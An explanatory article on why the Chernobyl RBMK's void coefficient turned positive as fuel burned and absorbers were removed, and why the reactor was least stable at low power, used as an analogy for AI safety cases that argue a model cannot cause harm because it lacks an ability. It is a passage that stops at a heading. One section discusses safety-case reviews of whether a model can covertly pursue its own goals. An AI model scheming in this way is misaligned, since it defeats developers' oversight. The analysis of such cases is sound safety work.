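# The RBMK positive void coefficient: a reactor property that reversed with operating state, and what it implies for AI models built to lack an ability

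## What are reactivity, a void coefficient and a designed inability?

The RBMK is a Soviet type of nuclear power reactor, and the accident of 26 April 1986 at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine destroyed one of them. A reactor's void coefficient measures how the chain reaction responds to steam in the core. Steam lowers the reactor's power if the coefficient is negative and raises it if the coefficient is positive. The RBMK's coefficient was negative with fresh fuel but strongly positive once the fuel had been in use for some years. A property that engineers attribute to a design can therefore hold in the states where they checked it and fail in others. AI developers face a similar problem when they argue that a model is safe because they built it without some dangerous ability, since people use the model in many more conditions than the developers tested.

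### The chain reaction and its time limit

A reactor produces heat by splitting atomic nuclei, mostly those of uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a nucleus and splits it, the fission releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core, other materials absorb some, and the rest cause more fissions. Fast neutrons are less likely than slow ones to split uranium-235, so most power reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons through repeated collisions.

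Physicists write k for the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the power stays constant. Reactivity, written ρ, expresses how far a reactor is from that steady state:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

A reactor's power rises when its reactivity is positive and falls when its reactivity is negative. Operators adjust reactivity by moving control rods, which contain a neutron absorber, into or out of the core.

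How fast the power rises depends on the small share of neutrons that are delayed. More than 99% of neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and the rest come from the decay of fission fragments, between a fraction of a second and about a minute later. The delayed neutron fraction, β, is about 0.65% for uranium-235. It is closer to 0.5% in a core with older fuel, because plutonium builds up and releases fewer delayed neutrons. Engineers also use β as a unit of reactivity, so +0.5β means a positive reactivity equal to half the delayed neutron fraction.

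Suppose the reactivity is +0.1β. The prompt neutrons, those that appear at once, cannot quite sustain the chain by themselves, and each generation has to wait for the late ones to make up the difference. Power then takes a little over a minute to double, which leaves time for an operator or an automatic regulator to act. At +1β the prompt neutrons are enough on their own. Above that point the growth depends on the lifetime of a prompt neutron, ℓ, roughly a thousandth of a second in a graphite reactor, and power multiplies by 2.7 in a time of about

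T ≈ ℓ / (ρ − β)

With β at 0.6% and reactivity at +1.5β, T is a third of a second. At that rate, the power would multiply about 8,000 times in three seconds. Reactivity above +1β is uncontrollable in the sense that no mechanical rod moves fast enough to keep up with such a rise, and only physical effects inside the core, or the destruction of the core, can end it.

### Two ratios

Water boils inside an RBMK. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void fraction is the share of the coolant's volume that is steam. The void coefficient is a ratio:

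void coefficient = change in reactivity / change in void fraction

The sign of the void coefficient depends on the water's role in the core. Water slows neutrons, which helps the chain reaction, and absorbs some, which hinders it. In most Western power reactors water is the only moderator, so when it turns to steam, the loss of slowing outweighs the drop in absorption and reactivity falls. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the slowing, so steam mainly removes an absorber and reactivity can rise, depending on the age of the fuel and what else is in the core.

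*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's revised report on the disaster, gives the destroyed reactor's void coefficient at its normal operating point as +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of void. If that value stayed constant, ten more percentage points of void would add 0.2% reactivity, about a third of β, and thirty more would add roughly 1β.

Steam is one feedback among several. When power rises, the fuel also gets hotter, and hot fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. The graphite warms too, but slowly. The power coefficient adds all of these together:

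power coefficient = change in reactivity / change in power

The void coefficient and the power coefficient can have opposite signs. The same table gives the fuel's temperature effect as −1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per degree Celsius. If a rise in power heats the fuel by 50 degrees and adds two percentage points of void, the fuel contributes −6 × 10⁻⁴ and the steam contributes +4 × 10⁻⁴, so the sum is negative. If the same rise adds four points of void, the steam contributes +8 × 10⁻⁴ and the sum is positive. At its normal working point the reactor was in the first condition, with a positive void coefficient and a negative fast power coefficient ("fast" leaves out the slow warming of the graphite). The void coefficient was still the largest component of the power coefficient, so when it changed, the power coefficient could change with it.

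The sign of the power coefficient decides what becomes of a disturbance. Suppose an operator pulls out a rod and so adds a reactivity of ρ₀, and call the power coefficient a. The power climbs by ΔP until the feedback cancels the addition:

ρ₀ + a × ΔP = 0, so ΔP = −ρ₀ / a

With a at −0.0005β per megawatt and ρ₀ at +0.05β, the reactor settles 100 megawatts higher. This negative feedback damps the disturbance. If a is positive, no higher power satisfies the equation. Each increase in power adds reactivity, which raises power further, until the rods or some other effect stops the climb. Similarly, a fall in power removes reactivity, which lowers power further. A reactor can still work with this kind of positive feedback. Canadian CANDU reactors also have a positive void coefficient, but it is small enough for their control systems to handle. Whether a reactor can be controlled depends on how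 much reactivity the feedback can add, measured against β, and how quickly.

### The RBMK and the state of its core

The Chernobyl reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, which generated about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Its core was a stack of graphite 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across. About 1,660 vertical fuel channels ran through the stack, each a zirconium-alloy tube 80 millimetres wide holding a bundle of 18 fuel rods. Water entered every channel from below at about 270°C and boiled on its way up, and the steam went to two turbines. Another 211 channels, with a separate water supply, held the control rods. The core was so large that a change in one part had only a weak effect on distant parts, so operators had to control how power was distributed across it almost as if they were running several reactors.

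Separate channels allowed a machine to replace the fuel in one of them while the reactor ran at power, so a mature core held fuel of many different ages. Engineers measure that age as burnup, the energy already drawn from a given mass of fuel. The design burnup for discharged fuel was 20 megawatt-days per kilogram, which an assembly at average channel power reached in a little over three years.

A new core has too much reactivity because all of its fuel is fresh. To offset this, the designers placed about 240 fixed absorbers containing boron in fuel channels at the first loading, in addition to the control rods. Staff removed these absorbers one by one as the fuel burned and the surplus reactivity shrank, so the core that ran for most of the reactor's life had a different makeup from the one that first started up.

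Two more quantities changed within hours. One, the operating reactivity margin, is the extra reactivity that would appear if operators withdrew every rod, measured as a number of standard rods. A low margin means few rods, or only the tips of many, remain in the core. Chernobyl's operating procedures set the margin at 26 to 30 rods for steady running at full power, allowed less than 26 only with the chief engineer's authorisation, and called for immediate shutdown at 15. The IAEA's advisers criticised the definition as imprecise. Very different arrangements of rods can give the same count, and the count does not show how far into the core each rod reaches.

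Xenon poisoning is a common reason for a falling margin. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of 6.6 hours into xenon-135, the strongest neutron absorber known. At steady power, the core's neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, fewer neutrons destroy it, while iodine made at the higher power continues to decay into xenon. The xenon can build up for about eleven hours before it declines. Operators have to pull rods out to keep the reactor running through this period.

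### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these properties comes from INSAG-7, a 1992 IAEA report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the agency's director general. The group wrote it to correct INSAG-1, its first report on the Chernobyl accident. INSAG-1, from September 1986, followed the account Soviet experts had presented in Vienna the month before and put most of the blame on the operators. In INSAG-7 the group shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design, although it still regarded critical actions by the staff as badly misjudged. It now named as one of the causes that the reactor had reached a state that no procedure specified and no independent safety body had investigated.

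The panel based much of this revision on two Soviet reports of 1991, which it printed in translation as annexes. Annex I is by a commission that the state nuclear regulator set up in February 1990 under N. A. Shteynberg. It compares the Chernobyl reactor's design, article by article, with the safety rules in force when engineers designed it. Annex II is by a working group under A. A. Abagyan. The group included the directors of the Kurchatov Institute, which was scientifically responsible for the RBMK, and of the institute that designed the reactor.

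How far to trust each annex depends partly on who wrote it. A regulator's commission had some reason to dwell on the designers' failures, although this one also faulted the Soviet regulators. The designers had reason to defend their reactor, so their admissions are more credible than their assurances. Annex II says the RBMK operates reliably and safely "in all authorized regimes", but lists among its drawbacks a varying void coefficient and insufficient protection against entering an unauthorised regime. Measured values on which the two annexes agree are fairly reliable. The panel warned that later information might change the picture again.

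### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. They now also appear in the safety policies of leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

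The simplest such case is an inability argument, which holds that the AI system cannot cause a given harm because it lacks the ability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out the idea using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant, nobody needs to guard the diamond, because the infant is unable to steal it. An adult robber in jail corresponds to a control argument, since the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds.

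Their standard version begins with a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker. The team lists ways an unrestricted model could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that a model could do if it could carry out any of those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after developers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on demonstrations of how to do them. The developers must also justify three claims that the tests don't establish: that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the model.

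Clymer and colleagues conceded that the last claim is hard to support, because a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan or use other programs). They proposed adding a margin of safety by checking that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks. They rated the argument as potentially strong evidence, but expected it to stop working for very capable systems, which would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

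In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which set out a template for cyberattacks and gave the most precise wording of the definition: the system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They observed that developers then relied largely on such arguments, often without spelling them out. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published a month earlier, had already used the term in a sketch of a complete case.

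Usage since then has stayed close to this, though it sometimes groups inability with refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category of "intrinsic" arguments, with the example of a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The same category includes models trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may still have the ability in full, and the safety case then depends on the model continuing to refuse.

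### Inability on purpose

Most inability arguments rest on tests of what a finished model can do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points to a second possible basis, knowledge of how the developers made the model. Nobody has to test whether GPT-2, an early text-only model from OpenAI, can process audio, because its architecture and training data show that it can't. A designed inability is a lack of ability that developers produce on purpose, so they can support it with both tests and records of how they built the model.

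Developers can produce a designed inability in several ways. They can filter the training data so that the model never reads the material that would teach it the ability. They can use knowledge localization, which steers the unwanted knowledge into a marked-off part of the model during training, and later delete that part. Or they can train the model normally and then try to remove the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning has the weakest record of the three. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Clymer and colleagues classed unlearning with control arguments.

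*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reviews studies in which filtering is harder to undo by later training the ability back in, but filtering is imprecise. One filter in that review caught 98% of the harmful material, but only 44% of what it removed was harmful, and the model lost more than 8% of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. So models "built without the ability" lack it to quite different degrees, depending on the method and the ability.

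It also leaves open the conditions under which the ability must be absent. A system's operating regime is the full set of conditions in which people will use it, including transients (changes from one condition to another) and foreseeable misuse. For a reactor, the regime includes every power level, coolant flow, rod position and fuel age that can occur in operation. For an AI model, it includes the tools, memory and scaffolding that users attach, any later training, and the length of time in service. The limits of the regime matter because a model without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through online retrieval, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks for an explicit description of the system to be deployed and its operating environment,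 as part of what a decision-maker must understand before approving the system.

Published cases do not always draw that boundary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers could not establish whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, memory and tools. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. The reviewers asked for the case to state how long it would remain valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the developer was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

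## Why did the RBMK's void coefficient change sign as its fuel burned?

When water in an RBMK core turns to steam, the core loses both an absorber and a moderator. The void coefficient is the difference between these two effects, which are similar in size, so a moderate change in the core can reverse the coefficient's sign. Griffiths, in *Lattice Characteristics that Influence the Change in Reactivity with Coolant Voiding*, describes a similar "delicate balance" in the Canadian CANDU, another reactor that keeps its coolant separate from its moderator.

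The IAEA's advisers listed five factors that affect the RBMK's void coefficient: the lattice pitch (the spacing of the channels), the fuel's enrichment (its percentage of uranium-235), its burnup, the number of additional absorbers, and the number of control rods in the core. The spacing is fixed, but the other four changed during the reactor's first years, and most of those changes raised the coefficient.

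### Absorbing and slowing

Each fuel channel runs through a column of graphite blocks 25 centimetres square. Fuel rods take up about half of the space inside the channel, and water fills most of the rest. Once the water boils, its average density is about half that of cold water. By a rough estimate from these dimensions and textbook neutron data, the water accounts for about a third of the slowing of neutrons and absorbs 3 or 4% of the slow ones.

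The effect of losing the absorption is easy to calculate. Let F be the slow neutrons that the fuel absorbs, W those that the water absorbs, and X those that everything else absorbs, including graphite, metal, control rods and additional absorbers. The fuel's share is F / (F + W + X). If the water disappears, the share becomes F / (F + X), so it grows by a fraction

gain = W / (F + X)

If F = 90, W = 3.5 and X = 6.5, the gain is 3.5 / 96.5, or 3.6%. If engineers add absorbers to the core and X rises to 26.5, the gain falls to 3.5 / 116.5, or 3.0%. Adding absorbers shrinks the gain but can never make it negative. The void coefficient is negative only if the loss from reduced neutron slowing exceeds the gain.

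Neutrons come out of the fuel rods fast, and water between the rods slows some of them before they leave the channel. Without the water, nearly all of them enter the graphite fast and slow down there. More of them are then lost because they pass back into the fuel at intermediate energies, at which uranium-238 captures neutrons very readily without splitting. Neutrons that finish slowing in the graphite still have to drift back to the fuel, and other material may absorb them on the way.

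How much reactivity the core loses this way depends on how much graphite surrounds each channel, which the lattice pitch determines. With very little moderator per kilogram of fuel, reactivity is low because few neutrons slow down before being absorbed. Reactivity rises as the designer adds moderator, reaches a maximum, and then falls, since every moderator also absorbs a few neutrons. Engineers call a lattice undermoderated if it has less moderator than the amount that maximizes reactivity, and overmoderated if it has more. Removing water from an undermoderated lattice lowers reactivity. In an overmoderated lattice, the graphite alone can do nearly all of the slowing, so removing water mostly removes an absorber and raises reactivity.

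The RBMK is overmoderated. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* concludes that a sequence like the one at Chernobyl can occur only in overmoderated reactors with a solid main moderator, not in an undermoderated reactor cooled and moderated by ordinary water. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactor combines a graphite moderator with water coolant.

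The designers had an economic reason to choose so much graphite. Shteynberg's commission wrote in the IAEA's Annex I that they wanted a high burnup for economy. It added that the uranium-to-graphite ratio they chose made a large positive void coefficient foreseeable in steady refuelling, the long phase in which staff continually replace old fuel with new. *Post-Chernobyl changes* (Bastien, 2000) describes one option after the accident, which was to change this ratio by removing enough graphite to move the reactor to the other side of the maximum. The plants already running changed their absorbers and fuel instead.

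### Why absorbers lowered the coefficient

The most important difference between a new core and an old one was the number of absorbers. Overmoderation does not explain why the coefficient was negative at first, since both cores had the same graphite. Chan and Dastur (1989) used computer models of the RBMK lattice to separate the effects of voiding on neutron absorption and on neutron slowing. They compared arrangements with absorber rods and arrangements with followers of different materials. A follower, which was graphite in the RBMK, is the section attached below a control rod's absorber. When an operator pulls the rod out, the follower moves up into the space the absorber leaves and keeps water from filling it.

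From the comparison, they identified a mechanism that makes the void coefficient depend on the number of absorber rods in the core. They found that this dependence weakened if the follower was made of a material that does not slow neutrons, and suggested using such followers as an economical way to reduce the coefficient.

The follower result points to a likely explanation. When a fuel channel contains water, some neutrons slow down right beside the fuel, which is the material most likely to absorb them there. When the water turns to steam, those neutrons slow down in the graphite instead, and nearby absorber rods can capture some of them. The more rods there are, the more neutrons the fuel loses, and the more the loss of the water's slowing reduces reactivity. Withdrawing a rod removes its absorption. If the rod has a graphite follower, withdrawing it also adds moderator in the same place,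 so the lattice depends even less on water to slow neutrons. Both changes raise the void coefficient. With a follower that doesn't slow neutrons, only the first change would occur.

Later calculations for a more powerful RBMK in Lithuania give an idea of how strong the effect is. In *An Investigations of the Local Non Uniformities in the Ignalina RBMK-1500 Reactor*, Sehgal and Balygin modelled a core configuration from August 1995, after the plant had put additional absorbers back to reduce the void coefficient. They chose five square regions of 64 channels each, gave the fuel in each region a uniform burnup of 8.5 megawatt-days per kilogram, and varied the control rods and additional absorbers.

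Replacing the additional absorbers in a region with ordinary fuel made the region's void effect five to seven times larger. With the absorbers in place, inserting control rods reduced the void effect rapidly until their combined depth in the region equalled that of about three fully inserted rods, and further insertion made little difference. Without the absorbers, the rods began to affect it only after they had gone in by at least a fifth of their total depth.

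Rods outside a region also mattered, because neutrons travel about two block widths in graphite, far enough for an absorber to affect several channels around it. With its own rods fully withdrawn, the region with the largest void effect had a value 2.5 times that of the region with the smallest. The rods inserted in the ring of channels around the first region totalled 2.2 metres, compared with 8.3 metres around the second. Sehgal and Balygin attributed part of the variation between regions to neutrons leaking out at the edge of the core.

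The sign also varied within a single core. Sehgal and Balygin calculated the effect of turning the water to steam in one half-metre layer at a time. Steam in the top and bottom layers lowered reactivity, because more neutrons escaped from the ends. Steam in a layer about 2.3 metres above the bottom raised it most. The calculations were for a modified core, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to Chernobyl, but the same code's results for the whole core compared well with measurements at the plant.

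### Plutonium and the age of the fuel

Burnup also changes the fuel. Uranium-235 is used up, and some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons especially strongly at about 0.3 electronvolts, a little above the energy of most slow neutrons in a reactor. Most of these absorptions cause fission.

Temperature therefore matters, because slow neutrons take on roughly the temperature of the material they last collided with. Tonkunas, Pabarcius and Slavickas (2020) modelled the Lithuanian reactor with graphite at about 480°C and water at about 285°C in *Evaluation of coolant density history effect in RBMK type fuel modelling*. Neutrons that enter a fuel channel from the graphite lose energy in the cooler water. If the water turns to steam, they keep that energy, and more of them reach the energy range in which plutonium absorbs strongly. In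 old fuel, this causes more fissions, which raises the void coefficient.

The data for Unit 4 fit this explanation. The IAEA's report lists a graphite temperature coefficient of +6 × 10⁻⁵ per degree Celsius among the reactor's design characteristics. Hotter graphite makes the slow neutrons more energetic, and the positive coefficient means that this raised reactivity, as expected in a core with a good deal of plutonium.

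In a CANDU, plutonium has the opposite effect. The CANDU's main moderator is cooler than its coolant, so neutrons gain energy from the coolant when they enter a fuel channel, and they don't gain it if the coolant is lost. The CANDU lecture notes *reactivity feedback examples* list plutonium's contribution to the void effect as negative. The total effect stays positive but shrinks as the fuel burns. To predict which way burnup will move the void coefficient, an engineer needs to know the temperatures in the lattice as well as the fact that burnup produces plutonium.

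Burnup alone does not fully describe a piece of fuel, because the density of the water around it also matters. Water enters an RBMK channel at about 0.78 grams per cubic centimetre and leaves at 0.2 to 0.25, so fuel near the top sits in much less dense water than fuel near the bottom. This changes the energies of the neutrons around it and the mix of uranium and plutonium it ends up with. Tonkunas and colleagues compared fuel burned at constant water densities of 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated that the reactivities differed by no more than 1% when the fuel was new and by up to 5.6% later on. Engineers commonly assume a density of 0.5 along the whole channel, and this still gave a void effect that agreed well with a calculation using the actual density profile.

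### From percent void to β

After the accident, other specialists calculated the combined effect of the five influences, and the IAEA's advisers reported the results. The void coefficient was −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of void for a fresh load of fuel, and between +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for a core in steady refuelling. The advisers also gave the effect of losing all the coolant as −2β for the fresh load and +4 to +5β for steady refuelling.

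The two sets of figures are consistent if the coefficient stays constant as the void fraction rises from 0 to 100%. For fresh fuel, with β at about 0.0065:

−1.3 × 10⁻⁴ × 100 = −0.013, and −0.013 / 0.0065 = −2β

For burned fuel, with β at about 0.005:

+2.0 × 10⁻⁴ × 100 = +0.020, and 0.020 / 0.005 = +4β

+2.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 100 = +0.025, and 0.025 / 0.005 = +5β

Some of the increase comes from the smaller β of older fuel. Using the fresh-fuel β of 0.0065, the burned core's void coefficient would be +3.1 to +3.8β.

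Boiling could not have added the full amount in a running reactor, because some of the water was already steam. An average density of 0.5 grams per cubic centimetre corresponds to a void fraction of about a third. Boiling the remaining water would have added about two-thirds of the total, or +2.7 to +3.3β, which is still well above the +1β at which power becomes uncontrollable.

The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly where the reversal came from. In a fresh core full of absorbers, removing the water's absorption adds about 3% to reactivity, so the other effects must subtract a little over 4% to reach a total of −1.3%. In a burned core, removing the absorption adds about 3.6% and the total is +2.0 to +2.5%, so the other effects subtract only 1.1 to 1.6%. Because the contribution from absorption changed little, most of the swing came from the plutonium and from the loss of the water's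 slowing of neutrons, which reduced reactivity less as absorbers left the core.

### What three reactors measured

Soviet engineers had been measuring the void coefficient since 1973, when the first large RBMK started up near Leningrad. Shteynberg's commission collected results from three reactors, all running on fuel enriched to 1.8%. For each reactor, the first value comes from a core with most of its additional absorbers still in place, and the second from a core with older fuel and few absorbers. The last column gives the rise in the coefficient per absorber removed.

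| Reactor | Absorbers, early | Void coefficient, early | Absorbers, late | Void coefficient, late | Rise per absorber removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | 211 | −0.22β | 32 | +5.1β | 0.030β |
| Chernobyl 1 | 215 | −0.16β | 39 | +4.9β | 0.029β |
| Chernobyl 2 | 179 | −0.38β | 40 | +5.3β | 0.041β |

The +5β figure is an extrapolation. No plant boiled its core dry to measure it, so the engineers must have measured smaller changes and scaled them up. All of the data come from power levels above half of the maximum, so they don't cover conditions at low power.

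The late measurements agree with the calculated +4 to +5β, but the early ones are much closer to zero than the calculated −2β. A first loading had about 240 additional absorbers, and staff had already removed some by the first measurement, which may explain part of the gap. At 0.03β each, the 29 missing from Leningrad 1 would account for about 0.9β, roughly half of the difference. The number of absorbers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Chernobyl 2 had the fewest at its first measurement and also the most negative coefficient.

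Absorber removal and fuel ageing happened over the same period, so the table alone cannot separate their effects. A change made after the accident helps separate them. RBMK plants installed 80 fixed absorbers to lower the void coefficient (Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues, 1993). The working group under Abagyan, in the IAEA's Annex II, put the number at 80 to 90 and added that operators also raised the reactivity margin from 26 to 30 rods to 43 to 48. Together these steps reduced the coefficient to about +1β.

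The fuel in those reactors was already old, so the reduction shows the effect of absorbers in a burned core. About 100 extra absorbers and rods lowered the void coefficient by 3 or 4β, or 0.03 to 0.04β each, nearly the same rate as in the table. The comparison is crude, because a control rod and a fixed absorber are not equivalent and each additional one has less effect than the last. It still suggests that removing absorbers raised the coefficient more than the ageing of the fuel did. Abagyan's group likewise wrote that the absorbers in the core largely determine how an RBMK responds to a change in coolant density.

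Burnup was still the underlying cause, because staff removed the absorbers to make up for the reactivity the fuel had lost. Each removal was routine and moved the void coefficient a few hundredths of β in the same direction.

### The move to richer fuel in 1976

The rising void coefficient caused trouble that operators could see. In a core as large as the RBMK's, power can tilt, growing on one side and falling on the other. The measurements confirmed that the tilt developed faster as the coefficient rose. At about +5β, the tilt took only three minutes to develop, and Shteynberg's commission described the reactor in that condition as unstable and difficult to control.

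In 1976 the responsible organisations decided to convert the RBMKs from 1.8% to 2% enriched fuel and to install a local automatic control system that regulated parts of the core separately. Newer reactors, including Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4, had 2% fuel from the start.

Richer fuel lowers the void coefficient because it absorbs more of the slow neutrons, which leaves a smaller share for the water. An atom of uranium-235 is about 250 times as likely as one of uranium-238 to absorb a slow neutron, so raising the enrichment from 1.8% to 2% increases the fuel's absorption by about 9%. In the formula for the gain, this reduces the effect of losing the water by about 0.3 percentage points, or a little over half of β in a burned core. That reduction was small compared with a rise of 5β.

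With the new fuel, the coefficient still approached +5β as burnup increased, even when operators kept the authorised margin of 26 to 30 rods. Annex I of the IAEA's report gives the burnup at that point as "1100-1200 MW-d/t per fuel assembly", almost certainly a misprint for megawatt-days per assembly. An assembly held 114.7 kilograms of uranium, so the corrected figure equals 9.6 to 10.5 megawatt-days per kilogram. The commission noted that Unit 4 had a similar burnup before the accident.

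The richer fuel probably delayed the rise without limiting it. The extra 0.2% is about 230 grams of uranium-235 per assembly. Splitting one gram releases roughly a megawatt-day, so by a generous estimate the addition supplied a little over 200 megawatt-days, or less than four months of output at average channel power. After that, the fuel was in much the same condition as the older type, and staff had kept removing absorbers in the meantime.

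A comparison of the two fuels supports this. The reactors with 1.8% fuel reached about +5β with 32 to 40 additional absorbers still in the core. Unit 4, with 2% fuel, had almost none left at a burnup where the commission put the coefficient close to the same value. The higher enrichment therefore seems to have offset the effect of removing the last few dozen absorbers, which was about 1β.

### Unit 4 in April 1986

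Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. When its operators began reducing power for maintenance on 25 April 1986, it held about 1,650 fuel assemblies with an average burnup of 10.3 megawatt-days per kilogram. Only one of the original 240 or so additional absorbers remained, and one channel was empty.

Three-quarters of the assemblies dated from the first loading and had a burnup of 10 to 15. If these averaged 12.5, the remaining quarter were fairly new, with an average of less than 4. The average burnup across the core was about half the design burnup for discharged fuel. A reactor that replaces its assemblies one at a time settles at around that level, because its fuel is always spread between new and fully used.

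The condition of Unit 4's fuel was therefore normal. The reactor had reached the steady refuelling phase, in which it would have spent the rest of its working life. Its void coefficient was equivalent to about +4β for complete voiding, but the design documents gave a negative value for this phase as well as for a fresh core.

In *Chernobyl*, a Canadian review of the accident, Howieson and Snell (1987) ranked how the void effect varied with operating state as the third most important aspect of the design, after the shutdown system and the containment. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* later calculated how much reactivity boiling could add at the average and maximum burnups in the Soviet data. It concluded that water turning to steam in the fuel channels contributed the most reactivity to the accident.

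Staff removed the additional absorbers over more than two years, which left the control rods as the main absorbers that could hold the void coefficient down. But operators could withdraw the rods within hours if they needed to compensate for xenon poisoning.

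## Why was the reactor least stable at low power?

A reactor with a large positive void coefficient can still be stable if its steam content changes little when its power changes. This was roughly true of the RBMK at full power. At low power, the same rise in output created several times as much extra void, so the reactor could become unstable even with the same fuel and rods in the core.

### The sum of the feedbacks

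Each term in the power coefficient multiplies a reactivity coefficient by the change that one extra megawatt causes:

power coefficient = void coefficient × (change in void per megawatt) + fuel-temperature coefficient × (change in fuel temperature per megawatt) + slower terms

The steam and fuel terms together make up the fast power coefficient. The slower terms come from the graphite and from xenon.

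Let v be the percentage points of void that an extra megawatt adds, and h the number of degrees by which it heats the fuel. With the coefficients that the IAEA gives for Unit 4, the fast power coefficient is

(2.0 × 10⁻⁴ × v) − (1.2 × 10⁻⁵ × h)

The sum is positive whenever v is greater than 0.06 × h, so a change in v can reverse its sign while the void coefficient stays the same.

### Why the first steam matters most

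At the RBMK's working pressure of 7 megapascals, about 70 atmospheres, a cubic metre of boiling water weighs about 740 kilograms and a cubic metre of steam about 36.5. A kilogram of steam therefore takes up 20 times as much space as a kilogram of water. If x is the steam's share of the mass, and steam and water flow at the same speed, then

void fraction = (x / 36.5) / (x / 36.5 + (1 − x) / 740)

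Raising x, steam's share of the mass, from 0 to 1% increases the void fraction from 0 to 17%, but raising x from 14 to 15% increases it only from 76.7 to 78.2%. A little steam displaces a lot of water in a channel full of water. Once steam fills three-quarters of the channel, the same mass of new steam mostly adds to the steam flow, with little water left to displace.

The RBMK covered this whole range. At full power the mixture leaving a channel was 14% steam by mass on average, and 22% at most, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In steady operation the reactor's heat turns feedwater into steam, so at a constant flow the steam share is proportional to power. At 230 megawatts, the outlet mixture is about 1% steam.

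The formula is a simplification, because real steam rises faster than the water and so occupies less of the channel. It still gives an outlet density of 0.20 grams per cubic centimetre, at the bottom of the 0.2 to 0.25 range for a real channel at full power.

### Where the sum turns positive

To find the crossover, we also need to know how much the fuel heats up per megawatt, which we can estimate from Soviet measurements. Shteynberg's commission reported in the IAEA's Annex I that the fast power coefficient was −4 × 10⁻⁴ β per megawatt when the void coefficient was between −0.2 and −0.4β, and +0.6 × 10⁻⁴ β per megawatt when the void coefficient was about +5β. Nearly all of the first value must have come from the fuel, because the void coefficient was so close to zero. If β is 0.0065, that value equals −2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per megawatt. Dividing it by the fuel's coefficient of −1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per °C gives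 about 0.2°C per megawatt.

Each row of the table below shows the effect of adding 100 megawatts. The calculation assumes that the temperature difference between the fuel and the water grows by 0.2°C per megawatt, which would make the fuel 640°C hotter than the water at full power. It also assumes a constant flow, a constant void coefficient of +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per point, a β of 0.005, and the same void throughout the channel as at the outlet.

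| Starting power | Steam share at outlet | Void added | Effect of steam | Effect of fuel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 MW | 14% | 0.6 points | +0.025β | −0.048β | −0.023β |
| 1,600 MW | 7% | 1.6 points | +0.062β | −0.048β | +0.014β |
| 700 MW | 3.1% | 3.3 points | +0.133β | −0.048β | +0.085β |
| 200 MW | 0.9% | 6.1 points | +0.242β | −0.048β | +0.194β |

The sum changes sign at about 2,000 megawatts, a little over 60% of full power. This figure is rough. If the fuel heated by only 0.1°C per megawatt, the crossover would be just above full power. Averaging the void along the channel, instead of using the outlet value, lowers the crossover to about 40% and reduces the sum at 200 megawatts to about +0.06β. Under all these assumptions, the sum becomes more positive as power falls. *Nuclear Engineering International* gives a lower threshold, describing a core in steady refuelling as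 dangerously unstable at 30% of full power or less.

### What the measurements covered

The positive measurement appears to contradict the main text of the IAEA's report, in which the advisers wrote that the fast power coefficient "remained negative under normal operating conditions". The two probably differ because the cores were in different states. Linear interpolation between the two Soviet measurements puts the power coefficient at zero when the void coefficient is about +4.3β. Unit 4's void coefficient at its normal working point was equivalent to about +4β, so its power coefficient would have been slightly negative, whereas the cores with +5β had a slightly positive one.

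Such a small negative power coefficient gives little protection. On the same line, a void coefficient of +4β corresponds to a power coefficient of about −0.3 × 10⁻⁴ β per megawatt. If an operator withdrew a rod and added 0.05β of reactivity, the power would have to rise by about 1,700 megawatts before the fast feedback cancelled the addition. In a fresh core, with a power coefficient of −4 × 10⁻⁴ β per megawatt, it would rise by 125 megawatts. The burned core's automatic regulators would act long before the power rose by 1,700 megawatts, so its stability depended mostly on its control system even at high power.

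Like the void measurements, these figures apply only above half of full power (1,600 megawatts). Shteynberg's commission found no calculations or experiments on the void coefficient below that level, or for transient and accident conditions. By the estimate above, the sum changes sign between 40 and 60% of full power, which is about where the measurements stop.

### Water close to boiling

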